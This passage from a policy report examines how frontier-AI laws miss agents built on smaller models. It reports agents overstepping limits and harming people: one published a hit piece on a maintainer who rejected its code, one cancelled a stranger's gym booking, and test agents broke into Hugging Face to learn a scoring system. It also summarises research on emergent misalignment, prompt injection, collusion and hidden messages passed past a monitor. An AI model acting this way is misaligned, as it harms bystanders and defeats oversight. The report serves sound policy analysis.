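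A less extreme case occurred outside the laboratory in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explains that the project had been receiving many poor contributions from coding agents, so it required a human who understood the changes to be involved in any new code. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, according to Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

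*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reproduces a second post in which Shambaugh considered two explanations for the agent's behaviour. A person may have told the agent to attack him, or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the behaviour may have developed from the agent's "soul" document, a text file that describes its personality. OpenClaw, the open-source harness on which the agent ran, supplied a default version that told agents to be helpful and resourceful and to have opinions. Both the owner and the agent could edit this file, so the agent's instructions could change while it was running without anyone reviewing them.

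The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said he or she had mostly left it alone. Shambaugh told Actuarial Review that he finds this plausible, partly because the agent was active for 59 hours without a break. The operator's account remains unverified. If it is false, a person used the agent to harass someone, and the only safety failure was that the agent complied. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request if it were made through their own websites.

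In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent that was trying to get its user into a class at an Australian gym. The agent found that the booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation, tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the waiting list, and told its user, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already." It had advanced its user's goal at a stranger's expense, and it is not clear whether the user minded.

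The most serious known case involved a frontier developer, OpenAI. In July 2026, agents it was running in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the model library. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the agents' main aim appeared to be finding out how the test's scoring software worked. Doing well on a test is an acceptable goal, but it doesn't justify attacking an outside company. Hundreds of agents were involved, so their interactions partly explain the attack.

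### Safety training weakened by fine-tuning

The last path starts with a model that behaves well when its developer releases it. A builder fine-tunes it on a narrow set of examples to make it better at one job, which changes parameters that also affect its behaviour elsewhere. The builder confirms that the model does the job better and puts it into an agent, but nobody repeats the developer's safety tests. The agent may now respond badly to situations the new training data did not cover.

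In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a computer security class, which suggests that the context of the examples mattered as well as their content.

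Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in much smaller models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, using sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. In some models, up to 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, while more than 99% of answers remained coherent. The smallest affected model had only 0.5 billion parameters and could run on a phone. Small size therefore does not prevent this kind of change, though its strength varied between models.

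Fine-tuning on this scale uses far too little computation to trigger the EU's modification rule. If each of 6,000 examples contains 500 tokens, training a model with 32 billion parameters on them takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. The lowest threshold at which the Commission treats a modifier as a provider is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 50,000 times as much. These experiments show that the choice of examples can matter far more than the amount of computation, on which the rule is based.

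The experiments used deliberately bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, which a firm training a model to read invoices would have no reason to include. But a firm could easily train a coding agent on old code full of security flaws, or a sales agent on conversations in which staff misled customers. In earlier work from 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions made the models of the time somewhat more likely to answer dangerous requests. These studies don't show how often the problem occurs in working agents, because the researchers mainly tested answers to questions rather than actions taken with tools.

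In tests by CAISI, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in 10 tasks that involved building a working attack on software without an openly malicious request. A safeguard can thus work in conversation but do little once an agent is carrying out technical work. These tests show only how easily someone could misuse the model by asking, because builders and users can also deliberately remove an open-weight model's refusals.

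### Which incidents fell below a threshold

The frontier laws applied differently to each of the four incidents, partly because of who built the agent.

| Incident | Model | Builder of the agent | Position under frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, December 2025 | Not disclosed | Amazon | American laws not yet in force; EU duties fell on model providers |
| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | Unknown | Anonymous individual using OpenClaw | No duties for an individual who trained no model; the model's status is unknown |
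| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI models under test | OpenAI | California's law covers OpenAI |
| Gym booking, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Private user with OpenClaw | California's law covers Anthropic, but not the user or the agent |

The gym agent fell below the thresholds because of who built it, even though it ran on a leading model. The same was probably true of MJ Rathbun. The AI Incident Database lists its model as an "unknown large language model", and Shambaugh reported that the operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. If so, any one of those companies would have had trouble recognising the problem, whatever its legal duties.

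None of the four incidents shows that a model below a compute threshold caused harm outside a test. This may mean that such harm is still rare, or only that nobody recorded which model was involved. The frontier laws do not require an office to report money it loses through an agent running on a small downloaded model, and journalists are less likely to write about such a loss than about an incident involving Amazon or OpenAI. The evidence that models below the compute thresholds can behave unsafely comes from experiments.

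### Are weaker models safer?

A weaker model is usually less able to do great damage, but it isn't reliably less likely to misbehave. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attackers hijacked 13 models with the models' scores on difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be a little more resistant (a correlation of −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open model below the EU threshold, both scored about 85% on the science questions, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

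The pattern is clearer among models from the same company. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on the small Haiku 4.5. Newer generations also tend to resist attacks better. When the researchers reused their successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. They conclude that a model's family and training methods affect its security more than its ability does. CAISI reaches a similar conclusion in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* and suggests that customers compare models' security when choosing one for an agent.

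OpenClaw's installation guide says that the agent works with many models but recommends the strongest one of the latest generation, partly to lower the risk of prompt injection. This is sensible advice for users who cannot test models themselves, and it contradicts the assumption that a smaller model is the cautious choice. But a small firm may choose an older open model because it is cheap or lets the firm keep data on its own computers. The firm may then use the same copy for years, while attackers learn from newer models.

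Ability matters much more once an agent has begun to do something harmful. The OpenAI agents could enter Hugging Face only because they were good at hacking. A weaker model with the same aim would probably have failed early. TechInformed reports that in the British and American governments' 32-step simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 step 17, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Lawmakers are right to focus frontier laws on this difference in ability if the purpose is to prevent catastrophes.

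But the margin of safety is shrinking. The two governments concluded that K3, when directed and given a way in, could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own. Many small businesses run such systems.

An agent needs little ability to cause harm in most office work. Paying an invoice to the wrong account is no harder than paying it to the right one, so any model capable enough to be useful can also do damage. The agent's permissions then matter more than its model. Suppose an office receives 20 malicious emails a year, each requesting the largest payment the agent can make. An agent on a weak model falls for 5% of them but can pay at most €1,000 at a time, so its expected loss is €1,000 a year. An agent on a stronger model falls for only 0.5%, but its owner trusts it with payments of up to €50,000. Its expected loss is €5,000 a year, five times as much,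 even though attackers succeed a tenth as often.

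## How harm arises from many agents at once

Testing one agent can miss harm that appears only when many agents are running. A failure too rare to show up in a test may happen every day across many copies, and copies that share a model may all fail at the same time. Several models working together can also do things that none of them would do alone. The frontier laws apply to each model separately, so a large population of agents running on small models can pose these risks even if the laws cover none of those models.

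### Rare failures in large numbers

Suppose customers run 500,000 copies of an office agent, and each copy takes 200 consequential actions a day, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. Together the copies take 100 million actions a day. If one action in 10 million fails seriously, there will be about 10 serious failures a day. A customer running one copy would wait about 137 years, on average, to see one.

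The builder could look for such failures by running trials before release. Statisticians have a rule of three for trials that all succeed. It comes from asking how high the failure rate p could be if n independent trials still had a 5% chance of producing no failure:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10 million with 95% confidence therefore takes about 30 million trials without a failure. A firm that ran 10,000 trials without a failure could rule out only rates above three in 10,000, and at that rate the 500,000 copies would fail 30,000 times a day. The deployed copies take 30 million actions in a little over seven hours, so the first large enough sample would come from customers' use on the first day.

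Testers can find a suspected weakness more efficiently by targeting it than by running random trials. If they think an agent will follow instructions hidden in an invoice, they can write such invoices and may trigger the failure within a few hundred attempts. But this works only for failures that somebody has thought of.

Ten failures a day may also be a good record, since half a million human clerks would surely make more mistakes. But nobody may notice that the losses have a common cause, as with the double payments described earlier.

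### Copies that share a flaw

This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but agents that run on the same model can fail for the same reason at the same time. Suppose the builder lets customers choose a model, and 30% of the copies run on one open-weight model that misreads a particular phrase as an order to pay. If a popular accounting program adds that phrase to its invoices, 150,000 agents may start making wrong payments on the same morning.

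An average failure rate can hide this danger. One event that affects 150,000 copies every 41 years gives the same long-run average as 10 separate failures a day, but a bank's fraud team can handle 10 cases a day and cannot handle 150,000 at once. More trials of the usual kind would not help, because even thirty million runs on invoices without the phrase provide no evidence about what happens when the phrase appears.

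The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the shared weaknesses of agents built on similar models. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), it warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, even when one organisation controls them all. It does not measure how large this risk is.

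In the prompt-injection competition described earlier, attacks that worked on the most resistant model often worked on the others too. Agents built on different models can therefore share a weakness, although using several models would still have protected some of the copies.

A shared model can also change a market without any agent malfunctioning. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from the DRCF, the joint forum of four UK regulators, raises the possibility that consumers will let their assistants search for and compare products. If 150,000 shopping agents using the same model rank the same kettle first, firms will compete to rank highly with that model instead of to offer the best kettle.

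The advantage of a shared model is that one correction can repair every copy if the model runs on its developer's servers. When customers have downloaded the model, each has to install the correction, and some never will.

### Models that are safe separately

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that it is not enough for developers to test whether their own model will help with a harmful task, as they usually do. Many harmful tasks combine difficult parts that are harmless on their own with harmful parts that are easy. A person can give the difficult parts to a capable model and the harmful parts to a weaker model that rarely refuses, and so get the harmful result even though the capable model's safeguards work as intended.

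In one experiment, researchers tried to get AI models to write programs that worked but contained a deliberate security flaw. They used 300 such tasks, three capable Claude 3 models and five weaker open-weight models. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it almost always refused. Llama 2 70B rarely refused but usually lacked the skill, and succeeded in at most about 3% of tasks, even when the researchers divided the work into steps. Together the two models succeeded in 43%.

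The gain varied between pairs. Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, while that of the larger Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. The evidence is limited because a language model wrote the tasks, GPT-4 rather than security experts judged the results, and all the models are now old. Current open-weight models can do much more alone, so people may need a second model less often. But success generally rose when Jones and colleagues replaced either model with a stronger one, and they expected combined misuse to become a bigger problem.

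Frontier laws may cover only one model in such a pair. The capable model's developer can assess the model and monitor its use, but will see only innocent requests. The weaker model may fall below every compute threshold, in which case nobody has to test it for dangerous abilities, either alone or in combination with other models.

### General ability from many limited agents

Combining agents can also extend what they do for legitimate users. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may emerge from a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. The paper defines AGI as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and calls the networked form "patchwork AGI". Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single system whose developer can test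 it.

They give the example of a group of agents that can produce a financial report together, although each has only some of the skills needed. One agent plans the work and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then writes the report.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow mainly because of cost. A leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough for one purpose, which creates demand for many specialised agents. Shared technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier to connect them. A better program for distributing tasks could then suddenly make the whole network more capable, without anyone training a new model.

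Such a change would not trigger a compute threshold, and there might be no release date on which to test the result. The researchers suggest monitoring whether groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, and whether stable clusters form in the traffic between agents. The frontier laws do not assign this monitoring to any regulator.

The argument concerns future networks, as the paper acknowledges. Its example is weaker than it was in 2025, because a single leading agent can now do much of the work in a financial report. Companies already use small groups of agents. The insurer Allianz has seven that cooperate on each claim for spoiled food, according to the DRCF, but they do one narrow job under one company's control.

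Larger groups may also be unreliable. If each of four agents is right 95% of the time and none corrects another's mistakes, the final result is right 81% of the time. With 20 agents, the figure falls to 36%. Agents that check one another would do better, but the Gradient Institute warns that they may reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating the work independently.

### Price collusion in experiments

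Competing sellers normally keep prices down because each can win customers by undercutting the others. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether AI agents would also undercut each other. Two agents running on GPT-4 each set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and it could leave notes for itself. Each agent's instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

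In this simulated market, each unit cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, neither of which would look suspicious to a regulator. Prices averaged 1.69 when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. They were even higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, when the instructions merely repeated the importance of profit.

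The agents wrote in their notes about wishing to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected their decisions, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had the first time. Agents also tended to answer a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own that lasted several rounds, which is how human cartels discourage members from undercutting the others.

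Fish and colleagues still found the effect when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Given the instructions that had led to the higher prices, the agents charged an average of 1.79, or 22% above the competitive price. In GPT-4 agents, an instruction to prefer early profits should have weakened the deterrent effect of future retaliation, but it hardly changed their average price.

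The scaffold can matter more. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which sellers offer identical products and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Simpler pricing algorithms usually end up charging close to cost there. Language-model agents kept prices high when they chose a price every round using a full record that included their competitor's prices. Their prices moved towards cost when they received only a summary and, every 25 rounds, set the probabilities that software used to draw prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit of a pricing agent has to examine how a firm deploys it, as well as its model and instructions.

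Agents can also restrict competition without setting prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that decided how much of several products to supply divided the market between them.

These abilities probably do not require a model above today's thresholds, since some models below those thresholds, such as Kimi K2.5, are more capable than GPT-4. Some capability is still necessary. When Fish and colleagues tried the small open-weight model Llama 2 13B in early 2024, it could not give its answers in the required form.

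Competition law applies to firms of any size, but it mainly forbids agreements between them, and two agents that separately learn to avoid a price war have arguably not made an agreement. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His warning was about what a company must understand about its own pricing software, and it does not settle whether high prices are illegal when nobody intended or agreed to them.

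### Shared resources and hidden messages

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) treats collusion as one of three basic ways groups of agents can go wrong. The others are miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals fail to work together, and conflict, in which agents' goals clash.

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested how groups of agents handle a common source of conflict, a shared resource. In one simulation, the agents decided each month how many fish to catch from the same lake, and the stock collapsed if they took too much. The researchers tested 15 language models in three such settings. Even the most advanced preserved the resource in only about 54% of runs, according to a summary by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor.

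The gym agent that cancelled a stranger's place on a waiting list suggests how this could happen in ordinary life. A single agent doing this moves its user up by one place. If everyone on the list had such an agent, the agents could keep cancelling other users' places until the list was useless to everyone.

Agents might also coordinate in ways that people cannot see. In another experiment that OwnYourAI summarises, GPT-4 passed hidden messages past an equally capable monitoring system 26% of the time, while the much older GPT-2 could not do it. This was a laboratory result, and the DRCF describes the idea that agents would develop hidden strategies in real markets as more speculative.

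### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The clearest evidence from a real market involves older software, not language models. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. According to OwnYourAI, Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competing stations. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the algorithms.

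Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite research in which firms that adopted AI pricing went on to increase their markups faster, but a firm can do that by predicting demand better, without colluding. The DRCF noted in March 2026 that all findings of collusion between language-model agents came from controlled or simulated settings.

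Two incidents described earlier show other effects of large numbers of agents. Hundreds broke into Hugging Face, and coding agents sent many poor contributions to matplotlib. No single contribution did much damage, but together they became a burden, and nobody had to coordinate the agents for this to happen.

| Effect | Observed outside the laboratory | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures across many copies | No public count | Calculation |
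| Shared weaknesses | No measured case | Attacks transferred between models in tests |
| Misuse of combined models | No measured case | Experiments with models from 2024 or earlier |
| General ability from a network | Only narrow groups of agents | Theory |
| Price collusion | Higher margins with older pricing software | Simulations with language models |
| Overuse of a shared resource | Volunteers' time at matplotlib | Simulations |
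| Joint attack | Hugging Face | None discussed here |

### What holds these effects back

Simulations leave out much of what limits agents in practice. The DRCF finds that most agents now in use handle a limited number of steps, often with human approval, spending limits or monitoring. Tomašev and colleagues add that networks of agents will stay sparse as long as agents are expensive to deploy, which would delay any collective ability.

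Limits on speed and volume work well against a shared failure. Suppose the 150,000 agents with the same flaw each try to send €1,000 to one fraudster's account. Without a limit, the loss is €150 million. If the bank freezes the account after 100 unusual payments, the loss is €100,000. The bank doesn't need to know which model the agents use or why they failed. A fraudster could spread the payments over thousands of accounts, but opening them takes time and makes discovery more likely.

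Human organisations also catch many errors after they happen. A supplier complains when a payment doesn't arrive, and an accountant notices a double payment in the month's accounts. These checks are slow but independent of the agent. They become less independent if the supplier, the accountant and the bank all hand these checks to agents built on the same model, which may then accept the same false invoice.

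Competition between agents can limit collusion. When Fish and colleagues paired two pricing agents, the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than the one whose instructions did not. Firms therefore have a reason to charge less than their rivals when prices are high. Economists also generally expect collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows. But both agents in the experiment still charged more than the competitive price.

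Regulators are also using agents. The CMA has built one that looks for drip pricing, in which a seller adds charges late in a purchase. Collusion is harder to detect because each agent's behaviour may look harmless on its own. The DRCF expects that regulators and firms may need new tools to monitor whole networks of agents.

These protections are strongest where an organisation already controls access and has money for monitoring. A bank can freeze an account within seconds. An open-source project can set rules for contributions, as matplotlib did, but a volunteer still has to take time to close the requests that break them.

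## Changing the test for who is covered

Frontier laws leave out many agents because coverage depends on training compute and company size. There are six main proposals for a different coverage test, and three cases help to compare them.

The payment agent is the ten-person firm's product described earlier. It has 200,000 users and runs on an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The research model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Its developer spends $3 billion a year on AI, but only 50 of its own researchers use the model, on isolated computers and without tools. A firm with $20 million in annual revenue trained the distilled model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on the outputs of a covered model. The firm sells access to it to 3,000 businesses, some of which use it to run agents.

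### Moving the compute threshold

The simplest change would keep training compute as the test but raise or lower the threshold. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, repeats the usual argument that compute is fairly easy to measure, tracks capability among models of the same type, and spares small developers if the threshold is high.

Lawmakers would have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. At the central rate of efficiency gains given earlier, it would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within two years to keep covering models of the same ability.

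The threshold would have to be even lower to cover the models inside many small agents. The six open-weight models compared earlier all fall between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^24 would cover them, along with the distilled model. It would also cover any model trained on 15 trillion tokens with more than about 11 billion active parameters, a size that can run on a good desktop computer. But the duties would still fall on the models' developers, and the ten-person firm would have none.

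A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP will grow from about 30 by 2027 to over 200 by 2030, an increase of almost 90% a year. At least 30 models had passed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, about 18 months before that many are projected to pass the American one. If that gap stays the same, the EU's presumption of systemic risk could apply to more than 200 models by mid-2028.

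The American figure comes from a 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado's article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, finds no strong technical basis for the figure.

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the model developer Cohere, suggests dynamic thresholds instead of fixed ones. Suppose a law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be at least 5 × 10^25. That would shorten the list, but all six open-weight models would fall far below it. A threshold can also vary with the danger. The 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that use biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

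The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow its thresholds to be raised but not lowered. Its July text requires the responsible official to review the thresholds every two years and consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, although such advances are normally a reason to lower a compute threshold.

Any new compute threshold would leave open which computation counts toward it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether a developer should count computation twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. They also ask whether a model that keeps learning after release continues to accumulate training compute. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so a model could be a frontier model in only one of them.

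### Measuring capability

Maldonado would replace the fixed number with a definition based on what models can do. Congress would direct CAISI to develop the definition in consultation with industry, using capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and CAISI would update it as the technology advances. The main argument for the change is that two models with identical abilities can now face different rules because one took more compute to train.

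This would not bring in most of the agents discussed here, because Maldonado wants to keep the category small. If the definition follows the leading models, models with a given level of ability will drop out of the category as the leaders improve, even if that ability remains dangerous. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, performed about equally well on AISI's short hacking tasks. Both could lose frontier status once newer models pulled far enough ahead, without becoming any worse at hacking. A fixed standard, such as completing a particular simulated attack, would avoid this, but it would cover more models every year as the ability spread.

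Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a capability test gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Such abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about which ones should cause concern.

A regulator could run the tests itself, which would reduce the incentive to avoid finding results that would bring a model under the rules. It would still need access to the models and a way to decide which to test. It would probably start with the models trained with the most compute, so this proposal may add a second step to the compute threshold rather than replace it.

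### Following distillation

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, included a test aimed at smaller models. According to National Law Review, the act defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

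The clause addressed a gap in compute thresholds, which can miss models trained by distillation. Lapowsky, who covered the negotiations for Transformer, reports that lawmakers meant the clause to reach firms such as DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained its models by distillation.

The clause would probably have missed R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. R1 came out in January 2025, a month before Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If Epoch's estimates are right, R1 cannot have learned from a model that met New York's definition, though later DeepSeek models could have.

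The cost conditions would have excluded most small firms as well. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The distilled model in the example would have cost about $4.2 million, so it would not have been covered. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original law also covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total. The clause could therefore cover a large company that relied on distillation, but not a small one.

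Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that removed the clause, and the reasons she gave were general. She objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments addressed this by following California's law. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her mentioning clearer requirements for published safety frameworks.

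Hochul does not appear to have explained why the law should leave out distilled models in particular. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes the omission without giving a reason. It also reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's, so the clause may have been dropped only because California's law had no equivalent. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources said of the omission, "They just let China off the hook."

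A distillation test is also hard to enforce, because the regulator has to find out where a model's training data came from. Large models wrote much of the text now on the web, so a developer can train on some of it unintentionally. The accusation that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model remains unproven, which suggests that distillation is difficult to prove. A developer might also use a large model to grade a smaller one's attempts in reinforcement learning, and argue that this is not supervised learning.

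### Covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company. In their sample wording, a law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration.

They compare AI companies with banks, which the United States often regulates as institutions, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products it approves one by one. A drug does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. AI developers also change their products constantly, and some dangers do not come from any single model. For example, a foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems a company relies on for safety.

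This approach would cover large developers' smaller models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained with about half the compute that the EU sets as its threshold, but a law that applied to everything OpenAI does would still cover it. The rule could also cover a company that runs hundreds of small models together, which a test applied to each model separately would miss.

A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier. Disputes over what counts as AI development seem more likely, because a company can use the same data centre for research and for serving customers.

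The weakness of this test is that it leaves out all other companies. Z.ai, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, would be covered only if it spent almost ten times that amount. A company that builds agents on rented models might not be covered, whatever its size, because the sample wording refers to developing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they do not have a very good answer for how to regulate those models.

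They also suggest a hybrid, in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering another company-based idea, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Neither proposal would cover the ten-person firm.

### Counting users

Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as a possible measure of a model's impact. They also recommend that lawmakers be able to update a measure's threshold, or replace the measure if it stops working. The EU's Digital Services Act already places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. No frontier law covers a model based on its number of users alone, although the EU considers that number when deciding whether to designate a model.

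Ball and Ramakrishnan make the best argument for this test, though they use it to support their own test. They note that an attack on a system used by hundreds of millions of people could cause dramatic harm even if the model has no catastrophic abilities. Hidden instructions on web pages could make many copies act against their users at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier companies to run the most widely used systems, but their argument also applies to a popular agent built on a small model.

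The number of users is a poor guide to the harm each one could suffer. An agent that suggests recipes to a million people may need less scrutiny than one that pays the bills of 500 large companies. The number is also easy to dispute, because one business account may serve 5,000 employees, and a seller can divide a product among several brands. With software that customers download and run themselves, nobody may know the total. A user threshold also applies only once a product is popular, so a developer could sell an untested agent to its first 100,000 customers.

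### Looking at autonomy and permissions

A test could instead measure what an agent can do without asking anyone. Watson's *Beyond Compute* includes this in a score of 13 weighted factors. Autonomy and agency count for 11% of the total, tool use for 4% and training compute for 7%. An assessor would rate a system on each factor, for example from 0 to 10, multiply each rating by its weight and add the results.

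Under this weighting, an ordinary agent can be dangerous and still get a low score. Suppose the payment agent scores 10 for autonomy, 10 for tool use and zero for the other factors, for a total of 1.5 out of 10. The research model might score 10 each for training compute, architecture and emergent capabilities, for a total of 2.5, although it has no access to anything outside the laboratory. Real systems would score above zero on most factors, but autonomy and tool use, which matter most for the payment agent, can never add more than 1.5 points. Watson does not explain how she chose the weights or give a score at which duties would begin.

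A simple list of powers would avoid this problem. For example, a law could cover any agent that can move money, delete business records or change live software without a person's approval. The argument for this rule is that permissions largely determine how much damage a mistake can do, as the interruption at Amazon suggests. The rule would cover the payment agent whatever model it ran on, and lawmakers could place the duties on whoever set the permissions.

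Builders could avoid such a rule by adding an approval button that users click without reading. Permissions can also change after the sale, when a customer connects a bank account or switches off confirmations, so a regulator would need records of how people actually use the agent. The rule would also cover far too many agents for any regulator to examine each one before release, because most useful office agents can change something important.

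### The three cases compared

The table assumes a compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a capability standard that follows the leading models, a threshold of 100,000 users, and the simple list of powers.

| Test | Payment agent | Research model | Distilled model | Main way to avoid it | What a regulator must measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | Covers the model's developer, not the agent's builder | Covered | Covered | Rely on more computation after training | Training compute |
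| Measured capability | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered only if close to the leading models | Avoid testing, or test poorly | Abilities, in repeated tests |
| Distillation from a covered model | Not covered unless its model was distilled | Covered as an ordinary frontier model | Covered in principle, but too cheap for New York's original clause | Conceal where training data came from | Origin of training data |
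| Company spending above $1 billion | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Divide or relabel spending | Accounts and ownership |
| Number of users | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Sell under several brands, or as a download | Active users |
| Autonomy and permissions | Covered | Not covered | Covers customers' agents, not the model | Add approvals that nobody reads | Permissions and logs of use |

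The tests that place duties on the payment agent's builder leave out the research model, which may be the most dangerous of the three if someone steals it or its developer gives it tools. Coverage can also depend on who owns the model. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

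Lawmakers can combine tests to narrow or widen a law. Requiring a system to meet two tests narrows it, as California's revenue condition does for the heavier duties. A law that applied to any system meeting either the spending test or the permissions test would cover both the research model and the payment agent. It would need different duties for each, because preventing the theft of a model and preventing a mistaken payment take different precautions.

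### The case for keeping frontier laws narrow

Many supporters of frontier laws would not want those laws to cover the payment agent. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a separate category for the most advanced systems as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government mostly agree. They might stop agreeing if the category grew to include thousands of ordinary products.

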